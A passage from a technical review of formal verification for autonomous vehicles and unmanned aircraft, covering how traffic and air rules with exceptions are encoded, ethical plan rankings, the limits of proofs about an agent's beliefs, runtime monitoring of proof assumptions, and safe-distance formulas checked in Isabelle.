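The simplest way to encode an exception is to put it in the condition of the rule that gives way. Webster and colleagues did this for the conflict near an aerodrome when they checked their first, reactive agent with SPIN:

□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) ⇒ ¬right)

The last condition suspends the ban on right turns while an object is approaching, so the head-on rule has priority. An ordinary model checker can handle this formula, and a reader can see which rule takes precedence.

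Without this condition, as in the AJPF version, the priority exists only in the agent's plans, and someone reading only the formulas couldn't tell which rule should take precedence.

This method becomes laborious as the number of rules grows. Three rules form three pairs that might conflict, but the sixty rules in Liu's thesis form 1,770. Most of those pairs will never conflict, but somebody has to check each one, and each new rule may require changes to finished formulas.

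### Ranking the possible harms

Programmers can give the agent a ranking of harms instead of a list of exceptions, and let it choose the least bad plan. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built such an agent and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate that study's definition of an ethical policy as a finite set of principles and an order that ranks any two of them, with ties allowed, by how unethical it is to violate them. For the unmanned aircraft, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

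In one of the aircraft examples, the aircraft must make an emergency landing. Landing in an empty field violates none of the principles. Landing on an empty public road, or in a field with overhead power lines, risks damaging property, and landing in a field with people in it risks harming them. Model checking every combination of available sites confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field, and makes similarly sensible choices in the other cases.

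*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of the study by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes how the agent chooses. The agent runs in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen, and starts with ordinary plans, which the researchers assume have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. The ranking of concerns matters only when none of these plans applies or the agent has tried one and it failed. The agent then asks an external planner for more plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. It compares these plans by their worst violations and, if those are equally bad, by the less serious ones.

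The researchers based three test scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the table, a higher number means a worse violation.

| Situation | Plans and the concerns they might violate | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up | Turn left: own aircraft (1), runway lights (2). Turn right: own aircraft (1), a person (3). Continue: a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
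| An intruder is still approaching head-on after the agent has turned right | Turn left: the turn-right rule (2). Emergency landing: the 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), another aircraft (4). Return to base: another aircraft (4) | Turn left, then return to base when that fails |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Field with power lines: own aircraft (1), the 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4). Field with people: the 500-feet rule (2), people (5). Empty road: the 500-feet rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) | Empty road |

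In the intruder scenario, the aircraft applies the head-on rule more cautiously than the 2011 agent did. It obeys the rule first and turns left only if the intruder keeps coming. A misread wing therefore never causes it to break the rule, but waiting takes time. Two aircraft flying head-on at 160 knots each close at about 540 feet per second, so waiting ten seconds to see whether the first turn has worked uses up about a mile.

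Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the intruder scenario, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any point and each plan succeed or fail. With shortened names, one of their four properties is:

□(B concern(objects) ⇒ B othersViolate(objects, aircraft))

If the chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan risks either that or hitting another aircraft. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

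These four properties don't fully determine the ranking. Suppose that after the left turn fails, a faulty agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four properties would still hold, because both plans risk a collision with another aircraft. Under the ranking, the agent should return to base, because that plan carries no other risk. The researchers say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

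Proving that an agent follows its ranking also doesn't prove that the ranking is right. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the numbers, from 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the rule for comparing plans, an agent with these numbers would drive straight towards the manned aircraft. The researchers report that their agent turned left, so the printed list is probably a mistake. But an agent with the reversed ranking could still pass every check that it follows its ranking.

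Dennis and Fisher therefore want ethical rules to be validated as well as verified. They validate the rules on scenarios where people can agree on the answer, such as the emergency landing. They argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve the rules in advance, and illustrate this with a program they wrote for a smart home.

If there was a fire at night, the program was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. Turning on the lights counted as a bad effect with a weight of 1 because it used electricity, and keeping people safe counted as a good effect with a weight of 10. But the program followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program did not evacuate the house. Someone could easily have approved all the numbers without noticing this problem.

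Another weakness of the aircraft ranking is that the agent considers only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or serious the violation is. It would therefore accept the certain loss of the aircraft to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to a person.

### A logic for rules with exceptions

A ranking of harms doesn't tell the agent what the law permits. Defeasible deontic logic is designed for that. Like other deontic logics, it can express permissions, and its rules can also lose to other rules. For the car behind the stationary van, the rules might be:

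- Rule A: if there is a solid line, crossing it is normally forbidden.
- Rule B: if it is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear, crossing the line is normally permitted.
- Rule B has priority over rule A.

If the program's only input is that there is a solid line, it concludes that crossing is forbidden. If it then receives the information that the car has to pass a stationary van and that the road is clear, it withdraws that conclusion and concludes that crossing is permitted. In ordinary logic, new information never removes a conclusion, so the rule against crossing would have to list its exceptions from the start. If the programmer forgets to specify which rule takes priority, the program avoids a contradiction by drawing neither conclusion, and the programmer can tell from the missing answer that something is wrong.

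Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to Queensland's overtaking rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes simulations of overtaking scenarios that tested whether the encoded rules could accurately determine when it was safe to overtake. An ontology, a structured description of the car's surroundings, supplied the facts. To check the results, the researchers asked experts in the field to interpret the simulations.

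Using outside experts is a good way to address the concern that programmers will fit the rules to the program, but the scenarios are only a sample. The logic handles exceptions and conflicts well, but whoever writes the ontology has to define vague words, such as when a van counts as "stationary".

### Rulebooks

In 2019, Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed a different kind of ranking, called a rulebook. Each rule in it gives every possible drive a score for how badly the drive breaks that rule, and the rules are ordered by priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for each rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better. The designers may leave some rules unranked against each other, so the rulebook sometimes doesn't determine which of two drives is better.

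Suppose a rulebook has one rule about keeping at least a metre away from obstacles, one about the solid line, and one about delay. The car behind the van has three options, with made-up scores:

| Option | Too close to the van by | Over the line by | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 min |

In each case here, keeping clear of obstacles comes first. If staying within the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits, however long the delay, because even a centimetre over the line outweighs it. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car crosses, but it would also cross to overtake a slow lorry, which the Highway Code forbids. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should cross or wait.

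None of these orders gives the right answer for both the van and the lorry. The designers would have to change the scoring so that crossing the line to pass a stationary vehicle on a clear road scores zero. Scores make rulebooks more flexible than a ranking of yes/no violations, since the car can choose a small violation over a large one. But somebody still has to write the exception and define "stationary".

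### How much traffic law can be programmed?

In 2017 Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, used Dutch traffic law to ask how far autonomous cars could follow the law. He concluded that existing logics can represent the structure of the rules but can't deal with vague terms or unforeseen exceptions. His argument has five main premises:

1. Most Dutch traffic rules are concrete. There aren't very many of them, they don't change often, and they hardly ever refer to the driver's state of mind.
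2. The rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict, but the law usually determines which rule wins. Traffic signs have priority over general rules, for example, and a police officer's instructions have priority over both.
3. One article of the Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or obstructs traffic. It covers situations that the specific rules miss, and it also overrides those rules when obeying them would be dangerous. Nobody can list all these situations in advance.
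4. Court decisions don't supply the missing detail, because there are too few of them and they depend too much on the facts of each case.
5. Even a clear rule may be hard for a car to apply. Road users must not cut through a motorised funeral procession, for example, so the car has to recognise one.

The second premise is well supported. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, but they needn't use the rightmost lane in a motorway traffic jam, and they must always obey an authorised official. Software can translate these priorities into a single rule: keep right unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an official directs you elsewhere. The SPIN formula handles its exception in the same way, but here the priorities come from the law.

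For the open-ended article, Prakken suggests that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, could agree on standards. A car doesn't need the full legal meaning of "danger" if it has a policy that keeps it within the law. A very cautious policy isn't always enough, though. Prakken gives the example of a car in California that Google had limited to 25 miles per hour in a 35 zone for safety. The police stopped it because it was holding up traffic. Since the Dutch article forbids obstruction as well as danger, a standard would also have to rule out too much caution.

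The first premise is less convincing for the Highway Code, because more of its rules are open to interpretation. Sartor and colleagues point out that many of the rules advise drivers to "take extra care" or look around. People know how to follow such advice, but a machine may need additional rules that spell out common sense.

Exceptions also vary between countries. According to Prakken, Dutch law excuses a driver who safely passes a red light if this is necessary to get an injured person to hospital quickly. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that drivers in Germany may not break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, because saving one person doesn't justify endangering another. Prakken expects his conclusions to apply to other Western countries. That may be true of the general structure, but a car would still need different exceptions in the Netherlands and Germany.

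Prakken also argues that the law should guide an autonomous car's behaviour but not fully determine it, because people accept some illegal driving, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit when everyone else does. This is harder to defend for an autonomous car than for a human driver, who decides each time and risks a fine. Sartor and colleagues note that an autonomous car's general rules of behaviour have to be settled when it is built. The manufacturer would therefore be deciding in advance that every car of that type may speed, which a regulator is much less likely to tolerate.

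A BDI agent would at least make it easier to judge a violation afterwards. Fisher and colleagues distinguish between a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit and one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. Only the second car has a good reason to break the rule, and a record of the agent's beliefs and goals would show which had happened.

Later work has made more progress with exceptions than with interpretation. Defeasible deontic logic and Sartor and colleagues' validators both handle exceptions, but the validators rely on correct sensor readings and so avoid the difficulty in Prakken's fifth premise. Language models may help with vague terms. A system like AeroEval, which uses them to check drone missions, could perhaps judge whether a van counts as stationary. The model checker could then take that judgement as an input, like a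 sensor reading, but it couldn't prove that the judgement was right.

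## What a proof about an agent's beliefs says about the vehicle

Suppose AJPF has checked an agent against a formula for a traffic rule and found no violation. It follows that the vehicle obeys the rule only if five premises are true:

1. The formula means what the rule means.
2. The program satisfies the formula in every run of the model.
3. The environment model includes every input that the agent can receive in service.
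4. The agent's beliefs are true whenever the formula depends on them.
5. The planners and controllers carry out what the agent chooses.

AJPF proves that the program satisfies the formula in the model. The formula may mistranslate the rule, as several published formulas do. The remaining premises are about the vehicle and its surroundings, and any of them can be false while the proof remains valid.

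### Inputs missing from the model

The usual environment model supplies or withholds each perception on a list at random, and it covers no others. Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists by hand and suggested automating this step so that nobody would overlook an input.

Researchers sometimes deliberately leave out an input. The 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues includes a system of four satellites that fly in formation under a leader agent. A satellite can tell the leader that it is holding its position, or that it has abandoned a manoeuvre because a thruster failed. Checking one property of a single satellite with thruster failures took 79 minutes and generated 16,609 states. For the whole group, the researchers left out thruster failures to save time. They then proved that if every satellite responds to its instructions, the leader eventually believes that the group has formed a line.

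If a thruster fails in orbit, the leader receives a message that never arrived in any of the runs AJPF examined. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover what the leader will do next. The researchers also excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. The first environment model for the platooning agent had a similar gap, because every lane change in it succeeded.

An input that looks impossible may be worth keeping in the environment model. Dennis and colleagues also wrote a cruise-control agent, and theirs let the driver brake and accelerate at the same time. No driver would normally do that, but a faulty sensor could report it. Removing the combination would have made the check faster, but the result would have covered fewer cases.

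### False beliefs

Fisher and colleagues describe a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. They proved this property:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The formula states that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble and it leaves believing the area is empty, the formula is still true, and Fisher and colleagues don't consider the system incorrect.

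To draw a conclusion about the survivor, the paper also assumes that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work. If so, the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the assumption about the sensors.

The cruise-control agent satisfies □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), so it accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Another part of the system calculates whether the distance is safe, and Dennis and colleagues assume the calculation is right. Suppose a programmer forgot to include the distance the car travels before its brakes respond. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with a delay of one second, the "safe" distance would be 30 metres too short. The formula would still be true in every run, including runs that end in a collision.

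Researchers still write properties about an agent's beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, from June 2026, gives as an example the property that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without having reached the goal.

### Commands that fail

Fisher and colleagues would like to prove that a satellite always believes it is on its planned path. They can't, because gas escaping from a broken fuel line may push it off. Instead they proved that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. Whether it succeeds depends on its thrusters and on the software that plans its movements. For that they use a separate assumption:

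A go_to_path ⇒ ◇on_path

The proof assumes that if the agent gives the command to return, the satellite eventually gets back. Control engineers would have to justify this assumption with their own methods. If a thruster is beyond repair, the assumption is false, and the agent may continue to intend to return while the satellite drifts away.

The researchers therefore also proved a property that allows for unfixable thrusters. In every run, the satellite either reports a problem to ground control or reaches a point after which it never stops believing that it is on course. Reporting the problem is a good way to deal with unreliable controls, because it gives the agent something useful to do when its commands have no effect. The property is weaker than a guarantee that the satellite stays on the path, but a satellite with a dead thruster can satisfy it.

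### The 500-feet experiment

In most of their checks, Webster and colleagues replaced the physical world with alerts such as "intruder aircraft". The rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft contains a distance, so they also built a model with distances in it. They started with an encounter in their flight simulator and proceeded in four steps:

1. In the simulator, the unmanned aircraft cruises straight and level towards an intruder flying directly at it. At 20,000 feet the sensor reports the intruder, the agent enters its emergency-avoid phase, and the aircraft turns right. When the intruder is out of range, the agent resumes the cruise and the aircraft turns left.
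2. The researchers noted the aircraft's heading before, between and after the two turns, and the time between the turns.
3. They wrote a simple model in Java that reproduced these headings and kept track of speed, latitude and longitude. Both aircraft stay at a constant altitude, and the intruder never turns.
4. They reduced the agent to the plans it needs for avoiding aircraft and ran it in this model under AJPF.

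The property was □¬B separationUnsafe, meaning that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. The model sets this belief from the true distance, so the belief can't be wrong in this experiment. The formula therefore amounts to a claim about the modelled distance, and the experiment doesn't test whether a real sensor would measure that distance correctly.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, there is only one run to check. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like ordinary testing, but reply that AJPF evaluates the property at every step and prints the history of any failure. This is convenient, but a simulator that recorded the distance at every step would provide the same evidence about this run.

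They then had AJPF try every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, to imitate a sensor performing below its specification. The property held in all 1,001 cases.

At the full range of 20,000 feet, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the model but came within 820 feet in the simulator. One reason was that the modelled aircraft turned instantly from a heading of 0° to 10.6°. The simulated aircraft turned at 0.83° per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept approaching. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the minimum separation to 929 feet, and the property still held for every range in a second AJPF run.

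The correction removed 200 of the 309 feet of error. The remaining 109 feet are on the unsafe side, because the corrected model still puts the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. A manoeuvre could therefore pass in the model and still break the rule. Webster and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining difference may come from the roll rate, which their model omits, since an aircraft takes time to bank before it can turn.

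This error probably makes no difference to the ranges they tested. Webster and colleagues report in their earlier account of the experiment that the uncorrected model gave a minimum separation of 944 feet at the shortest range. The figures 944 and 1,129 are in the same proportion as the two ranges, so the separation in that model is about 5.6% of the range. A gradual turn should reduce the separation by a roughly fixed amount, because the turn takes the same time at any range. The figures marked "about" in the table are estimates based on that assumption, because the researchers did not report them.

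| | Minimum separation at 20,000 ft range | Minimum separation at 16,700 ft range | Range at which separation falls to 500 ft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 ft | 944 ft | about 8,900 ft |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 ft | about 740 ft | about 12,400 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft | about 640 ft | about 14,300 ft |

At the shortest range tested, the simulated aircraft would still have about 140 feet to spare. But with a sensor range of 13,000 feet, the corrected model would show a separation of about 530 feet and pass, while the simulator would show about 430 feet and break the rule. Engineers could guard against this by checking the model against a limit of 609 feet, which adds the known error of 109 feet to the distance the rule requires. Alternatively, they could slow the modelled turns until the model always gave less separation than the simulator.

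The estimates also show that most of the 1,001 cases added little. If separation always grows with range, the shortest range is the worst case, and checking it alone would have been enough. Varying the intruder's path, which was the same in every case, would have been more informative.

An intruder flying on a parallel track 1,000 feet to the right would pass safely if neither aircraft turned. But the experiment used a placeholder sensor that reported any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course, so the agent would begin its manoeuvre. The right turn that gained 820 feet in the simulator would take the aircraft towards the intruder's track, leaving only about 180 feet between the two aircraft. The Planner in the full design might choose a better route, but the experiment took the right turn from a recording of one encounter.

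### Crude models and physical models

Webster and colleagues argue that a more realistic environment model isn't always better, using the example of a sensor that sends a single yes/no alert. AJPF tries both "yes" and "no" whenever the agent checks for the alert, so it covers every decision the agent could make in response. A model with positions and speeds can't add any decisions, and it may miss some if the alert never occurs. But the yes/no model contains no distances, so nobody can use it to show that the aircraft stays 500 feet away.

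Many models are possible between these two. A model might include the intruder's heading but not its speed, or record its position to the nearest mile or the nearest foot. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models at different levels of detail. They also suggest letting AJPF vary the intruder's starting point, speed and heading as well as the sensor range. This would be slow because the possibilities multiply. With 40 starting points, 36 headings and 10 speeds, the 1,001 cases would become more than 14 million.

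Results from different models can't automatically be combined, either. One result, from the crude model, is that the agent *eventually* enters the emergency-avoid phase after an alert. Another, from the physical model, is that the aircraft stays 500 feet away if the agent responds promptly. Combining them requires showing that the agent enters the phase soon enough to meet the physical model's condition.

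A delay has the same effect as a shorter sensor range, because the intruder keeps approaching while the agent polls its other subsystems. By the estimate above, the simulated aircraft could lose about 5,700 feet of its 20,000-foot range before breaking the rule. At a closing speed of 540 feet per second, that allows a delay of between ten and eleven seconds. The missing result is therefore a limit on the agent's response time, which engineers would have to measure on the aircraft's own computer or prove with a model checker that has clocks.

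### An agent that never knowingly does wrong

Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Fisher and colleagues separate the question of whether an autonomous system makes correct choices given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. They answer only the first and expect other methods, probably probabilistic ones, to deal with accuracy.

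This division makes assumptions easier to see. Any model of the real world contains them, and when the model is a large computer program, even the people who wrote it may find them hard to identify. If the proof is only about the agent, the researchers have to write each further assumption as a separate formula, such as the one about the satellite getting back to its path, so other engineers can see what they have to establish. The proof about the agent also still holds after a change of sensor, as long as the new sensor sends the same kinds of message.

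The division also matters after an accident. Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger because its beliefs were inaccurate, unlike one that knew about the danger and went ahead. They consider deliberate harm worse, partly because few safeguards would protect people from a robot that intended it. The distinction also helps with repairs, because an innocent agent needs better information, while one that knowingly chose the danger needs different plans.

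A vehicle can still have an accident without making a bad decision if its sensors miss a person or its software mistakes one object for another. The proof's value therefore depends on how accidents begin. If nine in ten began with false information, a perfect decision layer could prevent only the tenth, unless it was also cautious enough to allow for errors in its beliefs. The agent studies don't measure the proportion of accidents that begin with false information.

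People excuse a driver who made a reasonable decision on the available information, but they also require drivers to be able to see. British driving tests check eyesight as well as judgement, and a driver who caused a crash by not looking can't defend himself by saying that he believed the road was clear. An agent's own plans partly determine when it looks. VEC123's plans don't poll its detect-and-avoid sensor on the approach to an aerodrome, so it can remain unaware of another aircraft. A proof that the agent acts well on its beliefs should therefore come with a proof that it requests the information it needs.

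Another risk is that designers will avoid faults in the agent by giving it less to decide. Alves and colleagues, for example, left the judgement of a "safe gap" to the car's perception. This makes the proof shorter, but it no longer covers the hardest decision.

Dennis and colleagues wanted to include unreliable sensors in later work. In their example, sensor readings and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, and the theorem would guarantee a 97% chance that the agent never believes it is in a bad state. This would be more informative than a theorem that assumes perfect sensors, but it would still be about a belief. A sensor that fails to report danger makes the agent less likely to believe it is in a bad state, so worse sensors could raise the guaranteed probability. The theorem should instead give the probability that the vehicle actually reaches a bad state.

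### Detecting a failed assumption

Engineers can also check the assumptions of a proof while the vehicle is operating. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that this is necessary because nobody can confirm assumptions about a component's environment until that environment is fixed. They propose verifying the component before deployment and adding a monitor, a small program that checks the inputs and raises an alarm if they violate an assumption. The monitor can be wrong because an input library may change the format of the data before the component receives them. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore verify that an alarm corresponds to a violated assumption.

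*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes such a monitor. The robot's specification contains assumptions of the form □ψ, meaning that ψ holds at every step. A compiler turns each ψ into a constraint. At each step, the monitor uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether what the robot senses, what it does and what it senses next are compatible with each ψ. The monitor returns a list of all the failed assumptions, which the robot needs before it can work out how to recover.

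When an agent is checked with AJPF, the monitor and the environment model may describe different assumptions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues avoid this in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018) by writing the assumptions once, as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. They generate AJPF's environment model from this expression and use the same expression for monitoring. The data collection for the study contains two cruise-control agents with their trace expressions and verification results. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to cruise control and to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

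If an alarm goes off during testing, the developers can add the unexpected events to the model and run AJPF again. In the satellite example, the first message about a failed thruster would raise an alarm, and the developers would know to check how the leader responds. After deployment, there is no time to repeat the proof, so the vehicle has to hand control to a human or switch to a simpler behaviour whose safety does not depend on the failed assumption.

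Some evidence suggests that monitoring helps. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combines a proof in UPPAAL with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions during operation. In the evaluation, the system stayed safe in a wider range of environments than the assumptions covered. The study left to later work the cases of several moving obstacles and of obstacles that cross the vehicle's path, both of which a car would meet at a junction.

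A monitor can easily detect an input that the model didn't include. It can often detect a failed command too, by comparing what the agent ordered with what the vehicle did. False beliefs are harder to detect. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose that a vehicle should keep descriptions of its own components and of the limits within which a regulator certified it, and check that it is still within those limits. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to notice.

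When the robot's sensor misses a buried survivor, it sends the message "nobody here". This is a normal input, so the monitor raises no alarm. A second sensor of a different kind might detect the survivor, and the monitor could then report that the two readings conflict. If both sensors miss the survivor, the robot leaves without any alarm.

Many vehicles use neural networks to interpret camera images. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies a given property. The network may then make mistakes, as long as they don't affect the property. Proving that the network always meets this assumption is infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and its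 operating conditions. They therefore use the assumption to monitor the network's outputs during operation.

Assumptions that contain "eventually" are difficult to monitor. The theorem about the satellites assumes that whenever the leader has told a satellite to take up a position, the leader eventually believes it has received confirmation. A monitor can never establish that this assumption has failed, because the confirmation might still arrive after any wait. The engineers would have to set a deadline, and if they wanted the proof to match the monitor, they would have to prove the theorem again with that deadline.

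More recent work tries to make monitoring part of the whole system's assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that engineers usually keep evidence from development separate from evidence collected during operation, which leaves a fragmented argument that can't adapt when the system or its surroundings change. If the assurance case listed the assumptions of each proof, engineers could tell from a monitor's alarm which conclusions no longer had support.

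A monitor may correctly report a failed assumption too late for the aircraft to avoid a collision. Suppose the unmanned aircraft in the 500-feet experiment first detects an intruder at 5,000 feet, much less than the sensor ranges assumed in the proof. A monitor could immediately report that the assumption about the sensor had failed. But at a closing speed of 540 feet per second, the aircraft would meet in about nine seconds, and the avoidance turn alone takes 13 seconds. The monitor would have to detect the weak sensor earlier, for example by checking whether it misses aircraft whose positions are already known from their radio signals.

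## Checking the vehicle's movement instead of its program

Besides checking the assumptions behind a proof, a monitor can check a traffic rule directly. For this it needs a formula for the rule and a record of where the vehicle and its neighbours were at each moment. It doesn't need access to the decision layer, so the same check works for a BDI agent, a neural network or a human driver.

A movement complies with a rule if its path, recorded or planned, satisfies the rule's formula, whereas a program complies only if every path it can produce does. Checking movements therefore can't establish that a program complies, however many paths pass. If 2,500 randomly chosen drives contain no violation, it follows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one drive in 830 contains one.

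Checking a recorded path requires fewer assumptions than checking the program. The formula must still express the rule correctly, and the recorded positions and speeds must be accurate. But the record shows what the vehicle did, so there is no need to assume that its beliefs were true or that its controllers worked.

### A safe distance in metres

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. It doesn't give a distance, but one can be calculated. Suppose the following car travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate b, while the leading car travels at speed w and brakes at rate c. The following car covers vt before it brakes and v²/2b while braking, and the leading car covers w²/2c. The safe distance is the difference:

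d = vt + v²/2b − w²/2c

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for German motorways. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the leading one. With these values, the safe distance for a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 miles per hour) behind one travelling at 25 m/s is 9 + 45 − 29.8, or 24.2 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

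| Change | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.2 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 11.1 m |
| The following car reacts after 1 second | 45.2 m |
| The following car brakes at 7.84 m/s² | 36.6 m |

The last braking rate comes from *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016), which calculates it from the tyre friction of a car on a dry road. The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on assumptions about the driver, the brakes and the weather.

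The distance then becomes one statement in a temporal formula. With shortened names, the motorway rule is:

□((sameLane ∧ inFront ∧ ¬O[0,3] cutIn) ⇒ safeDistance)

The operator O ("once") refers to the past, so O[0,3] cutIn means the other vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, but it has three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. Without this exception, any driver could make the car break the rule by cutting in.

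Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses a more cautious formula that assumes the following car accelerates throughout its reaction time. With a one-second reaction and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises from 45.2 to 52.4 metres. RSS also has rules against cutting in recklessly and against taking right of way that nobody has given. Sogokon and colleagues cite critics who object that RSS aims to keep the car from causing accidents, not to avoid accidents altogether. RSS isn't a substitute for traffic law either, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that it has no basis in any national law.

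### Why the formula needed a proof

Comparing where two vehicles stop isn't always enough. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the lorry ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². If the car reacts instantly, it needs 45 metres to stop and the lorry needs 40, so the formula gives a safe distance of 5 metres. With a gap of 7 metres, the car's stopping point is 2 metres behind the lorry's, but the car would hit the lorry after 0.9 seconds, while both were still moving.

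When the vehicle behind is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, the safe distance may instead be (v − w)²/2(b − c), which is 10 metres here. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff dealt with this case using Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof), and proved that their checker reports "safe" exactly when emergency braking would avoid a collision. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the proof itself under the same title. The motorway study avoids the problem by assuming that the leading vehicle brakes harder than the one behind, which is cautious because a leader that brakes more gently is further ahead at every moment.

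Rizaldi and colleagues ran their checker on 3.9 million data points from US Highway 101, recorded every tenth of a second, and found that 99.74% were safe. This is weak evidence of how well people keep their distance, because the researchers set the reaction time to zero, reasoning that an autonomous car can react almost instantly. Two identical cars travelling at the same speed then have a safe distance of zero, so even a car almost touching the one in front would pass. When the researchers allowed for larger measurement errors, the share the checker could confirm as safe fell as low as 90.92%.

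### Overtaking in Isabelle

Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued in 2015 that a vehicle can't be held responsible for a collision if it provably obeyed the traffic rules throughout. This argument requires rules precise enough to check against a recording. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, applied it to three sentences of the German rule on overtaking:

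- □(beginOvertaking ⇒ safeRear): a driver who moves into the fast lane must not endanger anybody behind.
- □(merging ⇔ safeToReturn): the driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible.
- □(finishOvertaking ⇒ safeRear): the driver must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken.

The researchers interpreted "endangered" using legal commentaries and court decisions, including a 1954 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under this interpretation, the car behind may have to slow down, as long as it can do so safely and without a collision. The researchers therefore translated "not endangered" as keeping a safe distance from that car.

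They also had to define overtaking, which begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is completely back in its original lane. They proved in Isabelle that their program detects the lane changes correctly, and Isabelle then generated the monitoring code. Their numerical example used ordinary floating-point numbers, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors.

In the example, the car changes lane at 16.7 m/s with another car behind it in the fast lane at the same speed. Both brake equally hard, so the braking terms cancel, and a reaction time of one second gives a safe distance of 16.7 metres. The gap starts at about 20 metres. The planned path satisfies the rules about endangering and obstructing others but breaks the rule about returning as soon as possible.

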